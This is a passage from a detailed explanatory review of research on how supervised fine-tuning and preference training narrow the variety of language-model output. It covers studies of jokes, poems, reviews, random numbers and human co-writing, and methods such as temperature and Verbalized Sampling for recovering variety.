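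The study didn't compare ChatGPT with a base model or with people, so it can't show how much of the repetition came from preference training. Still, one would expect repetition from a reward that scores each answer separately, because it doesn't penalize telling the scarecrow joke 140 times if each user likes it.

One conjecture is that models have trouble with puns because they process text as tokens, which carry little information about sound. If so, a reward model built on a similar network would have the same trouble recognising a good new pun, and training would favour old jokes that raters had reliably liked.

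### Rhymes in the style of Whitman

Walt Whitman is known for his long, unrhymed lines. Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Bits of Grass*, asked three OpenAI models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, for 300 poems each in his style. Each prompt summarized what the poem should be about. Most of the results rhymed and had four-line stanzas. When the researchers pointed this out to ChatGPT and GPT-4 and asked for something else, the models usually wrote in the same form again. When GPT-4's prompt included 17 of Whitman's poems as examples, only about a quarter of the new poems broke the pattern.

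GPT-4 could reproduce five of ten requested Whitman poems almost word for word, so it did not lack information about him. The team also trained classifiers to distinguish the models' poems from Whitman's. For each of the three models, the classifier was right about all 200 test poems. Its accuracy was only 61.5 per cent, not far above guessing, on poems from an older GPT-3 model that the team had fine-tuned on Whitman's work. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model an unusual style as well as a common one. The classifiers' decisions come without reasons, so their accuracy does not show how much of the difference was rhyme.

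In a larger study, *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024) compared 5,760 poems from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with about 3,700 poems from the websites of two American poetry organisations. The GPT poems covered about 40 subjects and 24 kinds of poem.

| | Published poems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems with at least one end rhyme | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| Average share of lines that rhyme | 29% | 64% | 65% |
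| Stanzas with four lines | 17% | 67% | 60% |

The vocabulary was narrow too. Three-quarters of GPT-4's poems contained "echo" or "whisper".

The two collections contain different mixes of poems. Free verse and prose poems made up 22 per cent of the published sample but only 8 per cent of the models' poems, which exaggerates the difference in rhyme. Sonnets usually rhyme and were also much more common in the published sample, which reduces the difference. The gap in four-line stanzas is probably too large for the mix alone to explain.

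GPT-4 could follow some formal instructions closely. All but a few of its sonnets had exactly 14 lines. It also wrote in iambic metre less often than GPT-3.5, which Walsh and colleagues attribute to GPT-4 being better at avoiding regular metre when the form calls for it. But it sometimes used its default style anyway. When asked for a limerick, it once wrote five rhymed four-line stanzas. Walsh and colleagues caution that prompts matter a great deal, and that naming particular poets seemed to change the results in related experiments.

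One proposed explanation for why a model would rhyme when asked for Whitman is that nearly anyone can judge whether a poem rhymes, while free verse is harder to judge and many people don't enjoy it. Raters would then choose rhymed poems more often, and training would make rhyme the default even where it was wrong. This is a conjecture, since neither poetry study had access to the raters' choices or tested a base model. The rhyming could also have come from the example answers used in SFT. A simple test would be to score matched pairs of rhymed and unrhymed poems with a reward model.

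### Book reviews that lean towards praise

When preference training favours positive writing, it can make a model's writing less varied and carry the positivity into contexts where it doesn't belong. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) examined this in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, using reviews of 742 books. They took ten reader reviews of each book from Goodreads and asked several models for up to ten reviews of each. A classifier labelled every review as positive (1) or negative (0), and they averaged the labels for each book.

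The averages for the Goodreads reviews ranged from 0 to 1, while those for Llama-2-chat, the assistant version of Meta's Llama-2, were mostly above 0.85. So the model usually praised a book whether or not readers had liked it.

Wu and colleagues define generative monoculture as a narrowing relative to human-written source data:

$$\text{Dispersion}\big(h(x)\mid x\sim P_{\text{gen}}\big)<\text{Dispersion}\big(h(x)\mid x\sim P_{\text{src}}\big)$$

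Here P_gen is the distribution of the model's texts, P_src is the distribution of the human texts, and h picks out one attribute, such as sentiment. Dispersion can be any measure of variety, such as entropy. The definition applies to answers to a single prompt or to a collection of prompts.

Suppose nine in ten readers liked one book and two in ten liked another, but a model writes nine favourable reviews out of ten for both. The model's reviews match readers' opinions of the popular book. For the unpopular one, the entropy of the sentiment falls from 0.72 to 0.47 bits, and the difference in sentiment between the two books disappears. Sentiment has an upper limit, so pushing every review towards praise leaves less room for the reviews to differ. The unpopular book also shows a rewarded trait spreading into the wrong context, because the model praises a book that most readers did not like,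 much as goblins appeared in advice about ovens.

Wu and colleagues warn about a preference that "bleeds beyond its intended use", such as a preference for positive sentiment. They think the cause is probably alignment training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Those stages include SFT as well as preference training, and Llama-2-chat had been through both.

Some of the narrowing may come from the set-up. A Goodreads reviewer has read the book and formed an opinion, but one of the main prompts gave the model only a title and asked for a personalised review. The classifier also labelled every review as either positive or negative, so a recommendation with serious reservations could count the same as a rave. The team also removed generated reviews that a language model scored as too improbable, which got rid of incoherent text but may have excluded some unusual reviews.

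### A base model and its fine-tuned versions

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, could better isolate the effect of fine-tuning because they compared one base model, Llama 3.1, with four fine-tuned versions of it. Three came from Tulu 3, an openly documented training recipe. The first was trained with SFT only, the second with SFT and DPO, and the third with SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning. The fourth version was Meta's own assistant, Llama-Instruct. West and Potts tested each model at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

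They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers from each. All the fine-tuned models gave 7 much too often, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base model's answers were far more even, although 7 was its most common answer too. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing bias, probably learned from people, who also tend to pick 7.

When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in a row, the fine-tuned models covered the range more evenly, but mostly by avoiding repeats. Their most common result was a sequence with no repeats, which happens only about once in 650 tries when ten numbers are drawn at random from eleven. The most common result for both the base model and a real random-number generator was three repeats.

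The researchers then had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that could see their probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, it played whatever beat the model's most likely move. In hide-and-seek, it looked in the most likely of seven hiding places. The scores below are for the larger models and show the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
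|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
| Base | −15 | 51 |
| Tulu, SFT only | −21 | 6 |
| Tulu, SFT and DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −34 | −34 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50 | −38 |

These results bear on the dispute over which training step is responsible, because the step that causes more of the drop depends on the task, even with the same models and training data. In hide-and-seek, SFT caused 55 per cent of the drop between the base model and the DPO version. In rock-paper-scissors, SFT caused only 33 per cent, and DPO caused the rest. SFT's shares were similar in the smaller models, at 62 and 29 per cent. The last round of reinforcement learning made little further difference to the larger Tulu model.

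Creative writing needs more than unpredictability, so West and Potts also held poetry contests. The base model and two assistants, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu version, each wrote five four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People compared pairs of poems on the same topic and chose the more original, the more pleasant or the one they preferred. Each question was a separate task, with 60 comparisons per topic.

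The base model's poems won for originality on all four topics, for overall preference on one, and for pleasantness on none. Across the contests, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

Preference training could plausibly make poems less surprising. If raters mostly choose the pleasant poem, the reward model learns to score pleasantness and does not reward originality. Unoriginality is a different problem from repetition, because a model could write a hundred different poems that are all conventional, or repeat one highly original poem.

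The contests were small, with each poem appearing in only eight comparisons per contest. If the three models were equally original, the base model would have a one in 81 chance of winning all four contests by luck. The correlation of 0.34 is modest, so pleasantness explains only part of what people preferred. The raters were also not the people whose judgements trained these models.

### Counting different answers

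*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) directly counts how many useful alternatives a user would get, which embedding distance and similar scores don't measure. Two answers count as different if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names does not count as different.

The researchers wrote 100 of the benchmark's 1,100 prompts and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. The prompts include requests for a riddle, an African capital and a good car to buy. The researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt from 20 models at temperature 1, and a classifier sorted the answers into groups. The classifier agreed with human labels 79 per cent of the time on 100 test pairs, so small differences between models are unreliable.

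GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different answers out of ten, Gemini 1.5 Pro 1.9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8. Small open models gave many more, with 6.7 for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 5.7 for the smallest Gemma 2. Gemma 2's average fell with size, to 3.3 and then 3.0. But larger models did not always give fewer different answers, since the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 3.2 and the much smaller Llama 3.3 averaged 2.5.

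To take account of quality, Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability p. Their utility score averages the quality of k answers, giving each answer p times the weight of the one before and counting repeats as zero:

$$U_k=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,n_j\,q_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j},\qquad w_j=p^{\,j-1}$$

Here qⱼ is the quality of answer j, from 1 to 10, and nⱼ is 1 if the answer differs from all the earlier ones and 0 otherwise. The team set p to 0.8. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score only 2.2. If its second answer were instead a different perfect one, it would score 4.0.

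Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.4, so a typical user gained little by asking it again. The one-billion-parameter Llama gave much more varied answers, but many were poor, so it scored only 2.8. The smallest Gemma 2 scored highest, at 4.6. However, the quality ratings came from a reward model, which may have the same biases that narrowed the other models' answers.

NoveltyBench also compared the models with eight members of the research team, all at one university, who answered the 100 prompts they had written. Their answers were more varied than those of most of the models, and a less uniform group would probably have differed even more. The team tested no base models, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effects of size and pretraining data.

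### Similar answers from different models

If one assistant keeps giving the same answer, a user might try another company's. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how much switching would help. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026).

The team collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, 58 per cent of which asked for creative content. They chose 100 of these and gave each one 50 times to more than 70 models, 25 of which they reported on in detail. They compared answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

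When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from two different models had average similarities of about 0.71 to 0.82. The figure was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, and their descriptions of an iPhone case shared phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models, both from Alibaba, wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

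For each request, the team also took the 50 most similar answers from the 1,250 that the 25 models had written. If each model had its own distinct style, all 50 would come from one model, but on average they came from about eight.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures make the problem look worse than it is. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such answers in the original data had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

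Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the critics identified different ideas. In the original study, 61 per cent of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the effect is real, but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. In a revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the unrelated pairs as only a reference for the scale.

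The figure of eight models among 50 answers is also hard to interpret. If the 25 models were indistinguishable, 50 random answers would come from about 22 of them. Eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing, but nobody has established what a group of varied writers would score.

### Rivers of time in newer models

The original paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The paper describes two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 responses that the original team supplied from 43 open models. They found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, with 90 per cent of responses mentioning a river and only 3 per cent mentioning weaving.

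They repeated the request with 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers. Some models offered several metaphors, which gives the user a choice even if the river always comes first. Of the answers that gave only one metaphor, 85 per cent used the river.

Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so it makes the general problem look worse than it is. Across all 12, the most common idea accounted for 48 per cent of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The average similarity between one model's answers was 0.805, in line with the original study.

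The pattern has therefore persisted into models released in 2026. Its strength in the newest models is less certain, because the averages also include models up to two years older.

Human answers would be the most helpful comparison, because writers have likened time to a river since antiquity and people today might do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions and did not use them as a baseline.

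### Why different models agree

Similarity between models is weak evidence about preference training, because the models have much else in common. Companies train on overlapping collections of web text, so their base models probably favour similar words and phrases from the start. Some also train on answers written by other companies' models. For example, the SFT data for Olmo 3's Instruct line included answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two models trained on the same model's answers could learn the same phrases even if neither developer collected any preference data.

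Jiang and colleagues do not establish the cause. They suggest shared data pipelines and contamination from model-written text as possible explanations, and leave the roles of pretraining data, memorisation and alignment training to future work. OpenAI's models tended to resemble other companies' models more than most models did. This is consistent with other developers having trained on OpenAI's outputs, but doesn't prove that they did.

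Preference training could still increase a similarity that began elsewhere. Suppose two base models each compare time to a river 40 per cent of the time and divide the rest equally between two metaphors that the other never uses. Their answers would match 16 per cent of the time. If preference training raised each model's probabilities to the fifth power and rescaled them, as a bias towards familiar text might, each model would choose the river 68 per cent of the time and their answers would match 46 per cent of the time. This could happen even if the companies training the models shared no raters or preference data.

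Researchers could measure how much each stage of training adds to the similarity between different companies' models by comparing the base models and then comparing the models again after each stage, since comparing only the finished assistants cannot separate the effects of the stages.

### When raters disagree about equally good answers

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether reward models can recognise that several different answers are equally good. Most preference datasets have only a few judgements per item, which makes it hard to tell a difference in quality from a difference in taste, so the team collected 25 per item. This produced 18,750 ratings of single answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and 12,500 comparisons between two answers to the same request. People often disagreed about which answer was better.

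The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four models used as judges, and 56 language models whose scores were based on the probability they assigned to each answer. The scores matched human ratings less well when the answers had similar average quality or when raters disagreed strongly.

Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, so training overvalues one of them. At a small β, even a modest, mistaken difference in score could decide which answer the model gives, so raters' varied tastes would disappear from its output even though the data contained them.

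The drop in correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it would happen even if reward models were equally accurate everywhere. Suppose a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, the model's scores will correlate with quality at 0.89. If quality has a standard deviation of only 0.25 points, the same errors reduce the correlation to 0.45. A more direct test would measure how much the reward model's scores vary, relative to β, among answers that people rated equally.

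## When is reduced variety a loss, and when is it an improvement?

Much of the variety a base model loses in training is errors and irrelevant text, which few users would want back. But some good answers disappear too. That loss hardly matters to someone with one factual question, but it matters more to someone who wants several ideas to choose from, and to a group of people who all get their ideas from the same model.

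### The case for giving the same answer every time

Paul Christiano has defended consistent answers with an example. A user asks whether a claim is true, and the model puts the probability at 80 per cent. The intended behaviour is to say "probably" every time, not to tell 80 per cent of users "yes" and the rest "no".

Random answers would also be less accurate. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 80 per cent on a set of questions and its estimates are right, always saying "yes" is correct 80 per cent of the time. Saying "yes" to a random 80 per cent of them is correct only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time. People who use base models usually lower the temperature to get more reasonable answers, choosing to give up some variety. Christiano thought users often wanted consistency, perhaps usually, but not always.

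*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* extends this defence to open-ended questions. For each answer from Llama 2's chat version, the researchers sampled five answers from the base model. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of its information the chat answer already covered. Base answers that added something new tended to be unhelpful, while the helpful ones mostly made points that the chat answer already covered.

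Five samples are too few to catch useful points that the base model makes only rarely, and GPT-4 may favour the same traits that preference training instils. Length helped the chat model, whose answers to controversial questions were about eleven times as long as the base model's. But length can't explain all the similarity between answers, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the same questions were about a quarter as long as the chat model's and shared more of their words with one another.

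### Counting only the good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, tested the defence by ignoring output that nobody could use. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks, each of which described a program's input but not what the program should do with it, and sampled 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two valid programs counted as the same if they returned the same outputs, however different their code looked. The basic score is

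$$\text{effective semantic diversity}=\frac{\text{number of different valid programs}}{\text{number of programs sampled}}$$

Preference-tuned models scored higher on variety than base and SFT models when the measure accounted for quality, even though they appeared less varied on measures that ignored it. The gain over SFT was large for models trained with reinforcement learning, but not statistically significant for those trained only with DPO.

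The gain came from writing more valid programs. Among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than SFT models did. As an invented example, suppose each model writes 32 programs. If the SFT model writes 10 valid programs, all distinct, and the preference-tuned model writes 24, of which 14 are distinct, the preference-tuned model still gives the user more to choose from.

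The team also adopted a version of the score that compares programs in pairs and counts a valid program and a broken one as different. This version can make a repetitive model look more varied than it is, because the score can rise when more programs work, even if they all do the same thing. For example, if all the working programs in a set of 32 do the same thing, the score is 0.23 when 4 work and 0.52 when 16 work.

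For 100 story prompts, a judge model rated the quality and similarity of pairs of stories, and the researchers scored each pair by multiplying the two quality ratings together and then by 1 minus the similarity. Preference-tuned models again scored higher. But a model can raise its score on this measure by writing better stories, even if they are much more alike. Two stories with quality 0.4 each and similarity 0.2 score 0.13, while two with quality 0.8 each and similarity 0.6 score 0.26. On similarity alone, the judge rated the preference-tuned models' stories as less varied.

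### How much of the lost variety was error?

Karouzos and colleagues kept quality and variety apart. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured the embedding distance between all of a model's answers, Dₐ, and between its correct answers only, D_c. The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

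If training only removed mistakes, this share would be zero.

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with strict format requirements (IFEval) | 83.4% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

IFEval probably comes out highest because an answer is correct if it meets the format requirements, and texts with very different content can do that, so training had many correct answers to remove. Correct answers to a mathematics problem all reach the same result, so they can differ only in method and wording. Even the base model's correct answers to school mathematics problems varied little, with an effective number of different answers of 1.7, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the finished models.

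The low figure for HumanEval is only weakly reassuring, because embeddings made for ordinary text may miss differences in how programs work. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of the code instead, they found that the Think model's correct programs closely resembled one another.

These shares describe the whole of training, including SFT, so they don't show how many good answers preference training removed by itself.

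For stories, which have no correct answer, the gain and the loss are both large. The finished models won over 97 per cent of story comparisons with the base model, but the effective number of different stories in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. This is an improvement for someone who wants one bedtime story, but a loss for a novelist who wants 16 different plots.

Whether more variety lowers quality also depends on how the two are measured. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sampled five GPT-4o answers to each prompt by several methods. When they measured variety by vocabulary and quality with a reward model, quality fell sharply as variety rose. The trade-off almost vanished when judge models used criteria suited to each task. A reward model that gives familiar answers higher scores would make varied answers look worse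 even if users liked the unfamiliar ones just as much. However, judge models may have their own biases, and the trade-off was more noticeable for open models.

### The cost to repeated sampling

Developers often have a model answer a hard question many times and take the most common answer. This majority vote works if the model's mistakes are scattered. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and has a 60 per cent chance of being right on each attempt, independently of the others. The majority of 15 attempts will be right 79 per cent of the time. If the model instead gives the same answer to a question every time and is right on 60 per cent of questions, 15 attempts are no better than one. Voting does harm when the wrong answer is more likely. If each independent attempt has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority of 15 will be right only 21 per cent of the time.

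Karouzos and colleagues found that voting over 16 answers to school mathematics problems improved the base model's accuracy by 24 per cent and the finished Think model's by 0.4 per cent. But Think was already right 93 per cent of the time on a single attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model, so the difference in gains isn't a fair measure of what Think lost by giving less varied answers. Most users would prefer Think because it doesn't need voting to be accurate.

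On algebra problems, Think without its written reasoning and an RL-Zero model were both right about 49 per cent of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied as Think's, and voting improved its accuracy by 15 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for Think. Different ways of reaching the same number can't change a vote, so the variety among correct answers was probably a sign that the RL-Zero model's wrong answers varied too.

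On a set of trick questions, voting made every model less accurate. The models tended to agree on the misconception that each question was designed to expose.

Variety also helps when a test can pick out a correct answer. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct with one attempt (87.7 per cent against 81.2 per cent), but Instruct solved more with 16 attempts (98.2 per cent against 95.7 per cent).

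*Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026), a paper about companies rather than language models, gives a general formula for the value of choosing the best of m candidates with qualities X₁ to Xₘ:

$$V(m)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i X_i\big]-\mathbb{E}[X_1]$$

V stays the same if every candidate's quality rises by the same amount, but it doubles if their spread doubles. If quality follows a bell curve and the candidates are independent, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. For a varied model with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 would average about 6.8. A narrower model with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.3 would do better on the first attempt, but its best of 16 would average only 6.5. If its mean were 6.5, its best of 16 would average 7.0, and it would beat the varied model on both measures. These comparisons assume that someone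 can recognise the best answer.

### People who write with the same model

Two early experiments found that people's work became more alike when they wrote with a model's help. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 freelance writers, who produced 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from the base model davinci, and one with suggestions from the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. Writers had to request suggestions at least five times but could reject them all.

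The researchers reduced each essay to its key points and measured how much those points overlapped with those of other essays on the same topic. The average overlap was 0.1536 for essays written alone, 0.1578 for those written with the base model's help and 0.1660 for those written with text-davinci-003's. Only the increase with text-davinci-003, about 8 per cent over writing alone, was statistically significant.

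Writers took about a third of their text from whichever model they used, so heavier reliance on text-davinci-003 doesn't explain the result. The extra similarity came from the text the model contributed, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. The comparison is unusually direct evidence because it includes a base model, though OpenAI's two models differed in more than preference training.

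Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, some for up to five, and the rest had no help. Another 600 people rated the results:

| Compared with no help | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (such as suitability for publication) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
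| Similarity to the other stories in the group, as a share of the range among unaided stories | +10.7% | +8.9% |

Writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity gained the most from using the model, and those who scored highest gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the model but the stories as a whole become less varied.

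The rise in similarity was less than one point on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiment also had no group that received ideas from a person, so it doesn't show whether a narrow set of human suggestions would have had the same effect.

### Replications and exceptions

Most later work also finds that variety falls. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants, though some of the studies may not have measured variety. The ideas of people working with AI were less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations, which is a large effect.

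Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, changed one part of the story experiment by having GPT-4o invent plots as ten different characters. The average similarity between plots was 91 out of 100 when they ran the original prompt 30 times, and 83 between plots from different characters. People who wrote from the characters' plots produced stories about as varied as those of people who wrote without help.

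With only 97 stories, the study could have missed a modest rise in similarity. It also isn't a failed replication, because the writers received different material. The result suggests that stories converge when writers all get much the same ideas, and that using a model doesn't necessarily cause this.

In a large experiment reported in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people who saw many AI-written ideas submitted a more varied pool of ideas than a control group, the opposite of the usual effect. Two ideas picked at random from the high-exposure pool would be further apart than two from the control pool about 63 to 66 per cent of the time.

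A formula from Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, shows how AI ideas could have either effect. If a fraction x of people use a model, the average difference between two pieces of work is

$$D(x)=(1-x)^2D_{HH}+x^2D_{AA}+2x(1-x)D_{HA}$$

Here D_HH is the average difference between two unaided pieces, D_AA between two aided ones, and D_HA between one of each. Suppose these are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7. If a quarter of people use the model, variety rises slightly, from 0.6 to 0.61, because aided pieces differ more from unaided ones than unaided ones differ from each other. Variety falls to 0.55 if half use it and to 0.2 if everyone does. A few AI ideas can therefore increase the variety of a pool, even if many would reduce it. It is unknown whether this explains the exceptional experiment.

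Nguyen and colleagues collected scientific hypotheses and short stories from people working alone or with the open model Qwen3-235B, with 50 pieces for each combination of task and way of working. They then mixed aided and unaided work in different proportions to calculate what happens as more people use the model. As the share of aided work rose, average quality generally improved and variety generally fell. Variety fell most when people copied the model's answer, and less when they edited its draft or had it polish theirs. Because the work was mixed after it was collected, participants couldn't notice that an idea had become common and try something else.

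The stage at which people use the model also matters. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a preregistered study of metaphors, most of the lost variety came from using AI to generate ideas. A varied group of writers kept its advantage only if its members continued to come up with their own ideas.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that writing on online platforms became more uniform in complexity after ChatGPT's launch. Other things changed in the same period, so the timing is weak evidence that ChatGPT was the cause. But in the paper's experiments, human texts polished by models also became more alike in style while keeping their meaning. A more uniform style could help people reading technical manuals but disappoint those reading memoirs.

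Except for the essay experiment, these studies compare work done with and without a fully trained assistant, or with different ways of using one. They show how uniform suggestions can affect a group's work, but not how much of the uniformity comes from preference training.

### A rule for telling harmful from useful narrowing

When Jain and colleagues used general requests for different answers on questions with one correct answer, models gave about two different answers in five attempts, so at least one had to be wrong. The researchers sort tasks into eight kinds according to which differences a user would care about:

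| Task | Example | Variety worth having |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Different correct answers |
| Random choice | Rolling an imaginary die | Different outcomes |
| Problem with one solution | Counting the divisors of 196 | Different methods |
| Practical or design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Different solutions |
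| Factual explanation | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Different factual perspectives |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Different plots, forms or tones |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | Different views |

In a small test with 22 people, judgements based on these categories largely matched people's own judgements of whether two answers were meaningfully different. The test excluded problems that have only one solution because the participants didn't know enough mathematics.

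The table leads to a rule based on counting the answers that a user would have no good reason to reject and that differ in ways that matter for the task. If training leaves that number unchanged, the narrowing was useful because it removed only errors and irrelevant differences. If the number falls, training has removed something of value, and the harm depends on how many answers people will use. A person who asks once for a Mother's Day gift idea may be happy with scented candles, but the loss becomes noticeable when that person asks for ten more ideas, or when a million people ask once each and all buy candles.

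## How can variety be preserved or recovered?

Asking an assistant for several answers at once, with a probability for each, brings back much of the variety that fine-tuning hides, and anyone can do it without retraining the model. Raising the temperature is less reliable. Developers can also change the training, for instance by giving higher rewards to answers that differ from one another or by setting how often each view should appear. These changes have worked in experiments, mostly on small models, but someone still has to decide which mix of answers is right.

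### Raising the temperature

At temperature T, the program replaces each token's probability p(x) with

$$p_T(x)=\frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{x'}p(x')^{1/T}}$$

as *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) sets out. Temperatures above 1 move probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones, but the effect depends on how lopsided the probabilities were. At temperature 2, odds of 9 to 1 fall to 3 to 1, while odds of a million to 1 only fall to a thousand to 1.

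Fine-tuned models can favour one token so strongly that raising the temperature restores little variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. Across their tests, the scores of the two most likely tokens differed by 3.75 to more than 16 nats. A gap of 14 nats means odds of about 1.2 million to 1. Reducing those odds to 70 to 30 would require a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's interface allows no more than 2. At a temperature of 2, the less likely token would still appear only about once in 1,100 tries.

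Temperature also acts at every position, including those where only one token makes sense. Suppose that at each position the model gives a sensible token a 99.9 per cent probability and a token that would ruin the answer 0.1 per cent. At temperature 1, 82 per cent of 200-token answers avoid the bad token. At temperature 2, the bad token's probability rises to about 3 per cent at each position, and only 0.2 per cent of answers avoid it.

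*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that OLMo, an open model, needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training text. At that setting, however, more of its output fell outside the range of the training text, and a separate language model assigned it a lower probability.

Still, higher temperatures help some models. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) measures how closely models' answers match a required random distribution. Raising the temperature improved the scores of all three models in its temperature test, and Nemotron-3 Super, with 120 billion parameters, did best at around 1.2. But the much smaller OLMo-3 7B also produced more values far outside the intended range. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) found that novelty stayed fairly flat as temperature rose in Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, but increased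 more in models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The results could be mixed because some models' probabilities were more lopsided than others'.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed that raters favour typical text, also designed a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling to recover variety. Instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee", the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The model still gives its most likely reply, but that reply is now a range of jokes. Users can ask for more unusual answers by requiring each one to have a probability below, say, 0.10.

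The team tested Verbalized Sampling on ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. For poems, stories and jokes, embedding distance was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with ordinary prompts. The paper prints three stories from each method that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye". With the ordinary prompt, a woman called Elara vanishes in all three. With Verbalized Sampling, one story is about an email from an old friend, one is about the last star going out, and one is about a DJ who collapses mid-song.

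Results from the Tulu 3 models, which West and Potts also tested, suggest that much of the variety can be recovered after fine-tuning. The 70-billion-parameter base model's poems had an embedding distance of 45.4 per cent. With ordinary prompts, this fell to 20.8 per cent after SFT and 10.8 per cent after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at about 30 per cent throughout fine-tuning, roughly two-thirds of the base model's level.

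Part of the improvement comes simply from asking for a list. In a human study, 30 people per task rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, an ordinary list gave 93 per cent of the improvement. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities mattered more.

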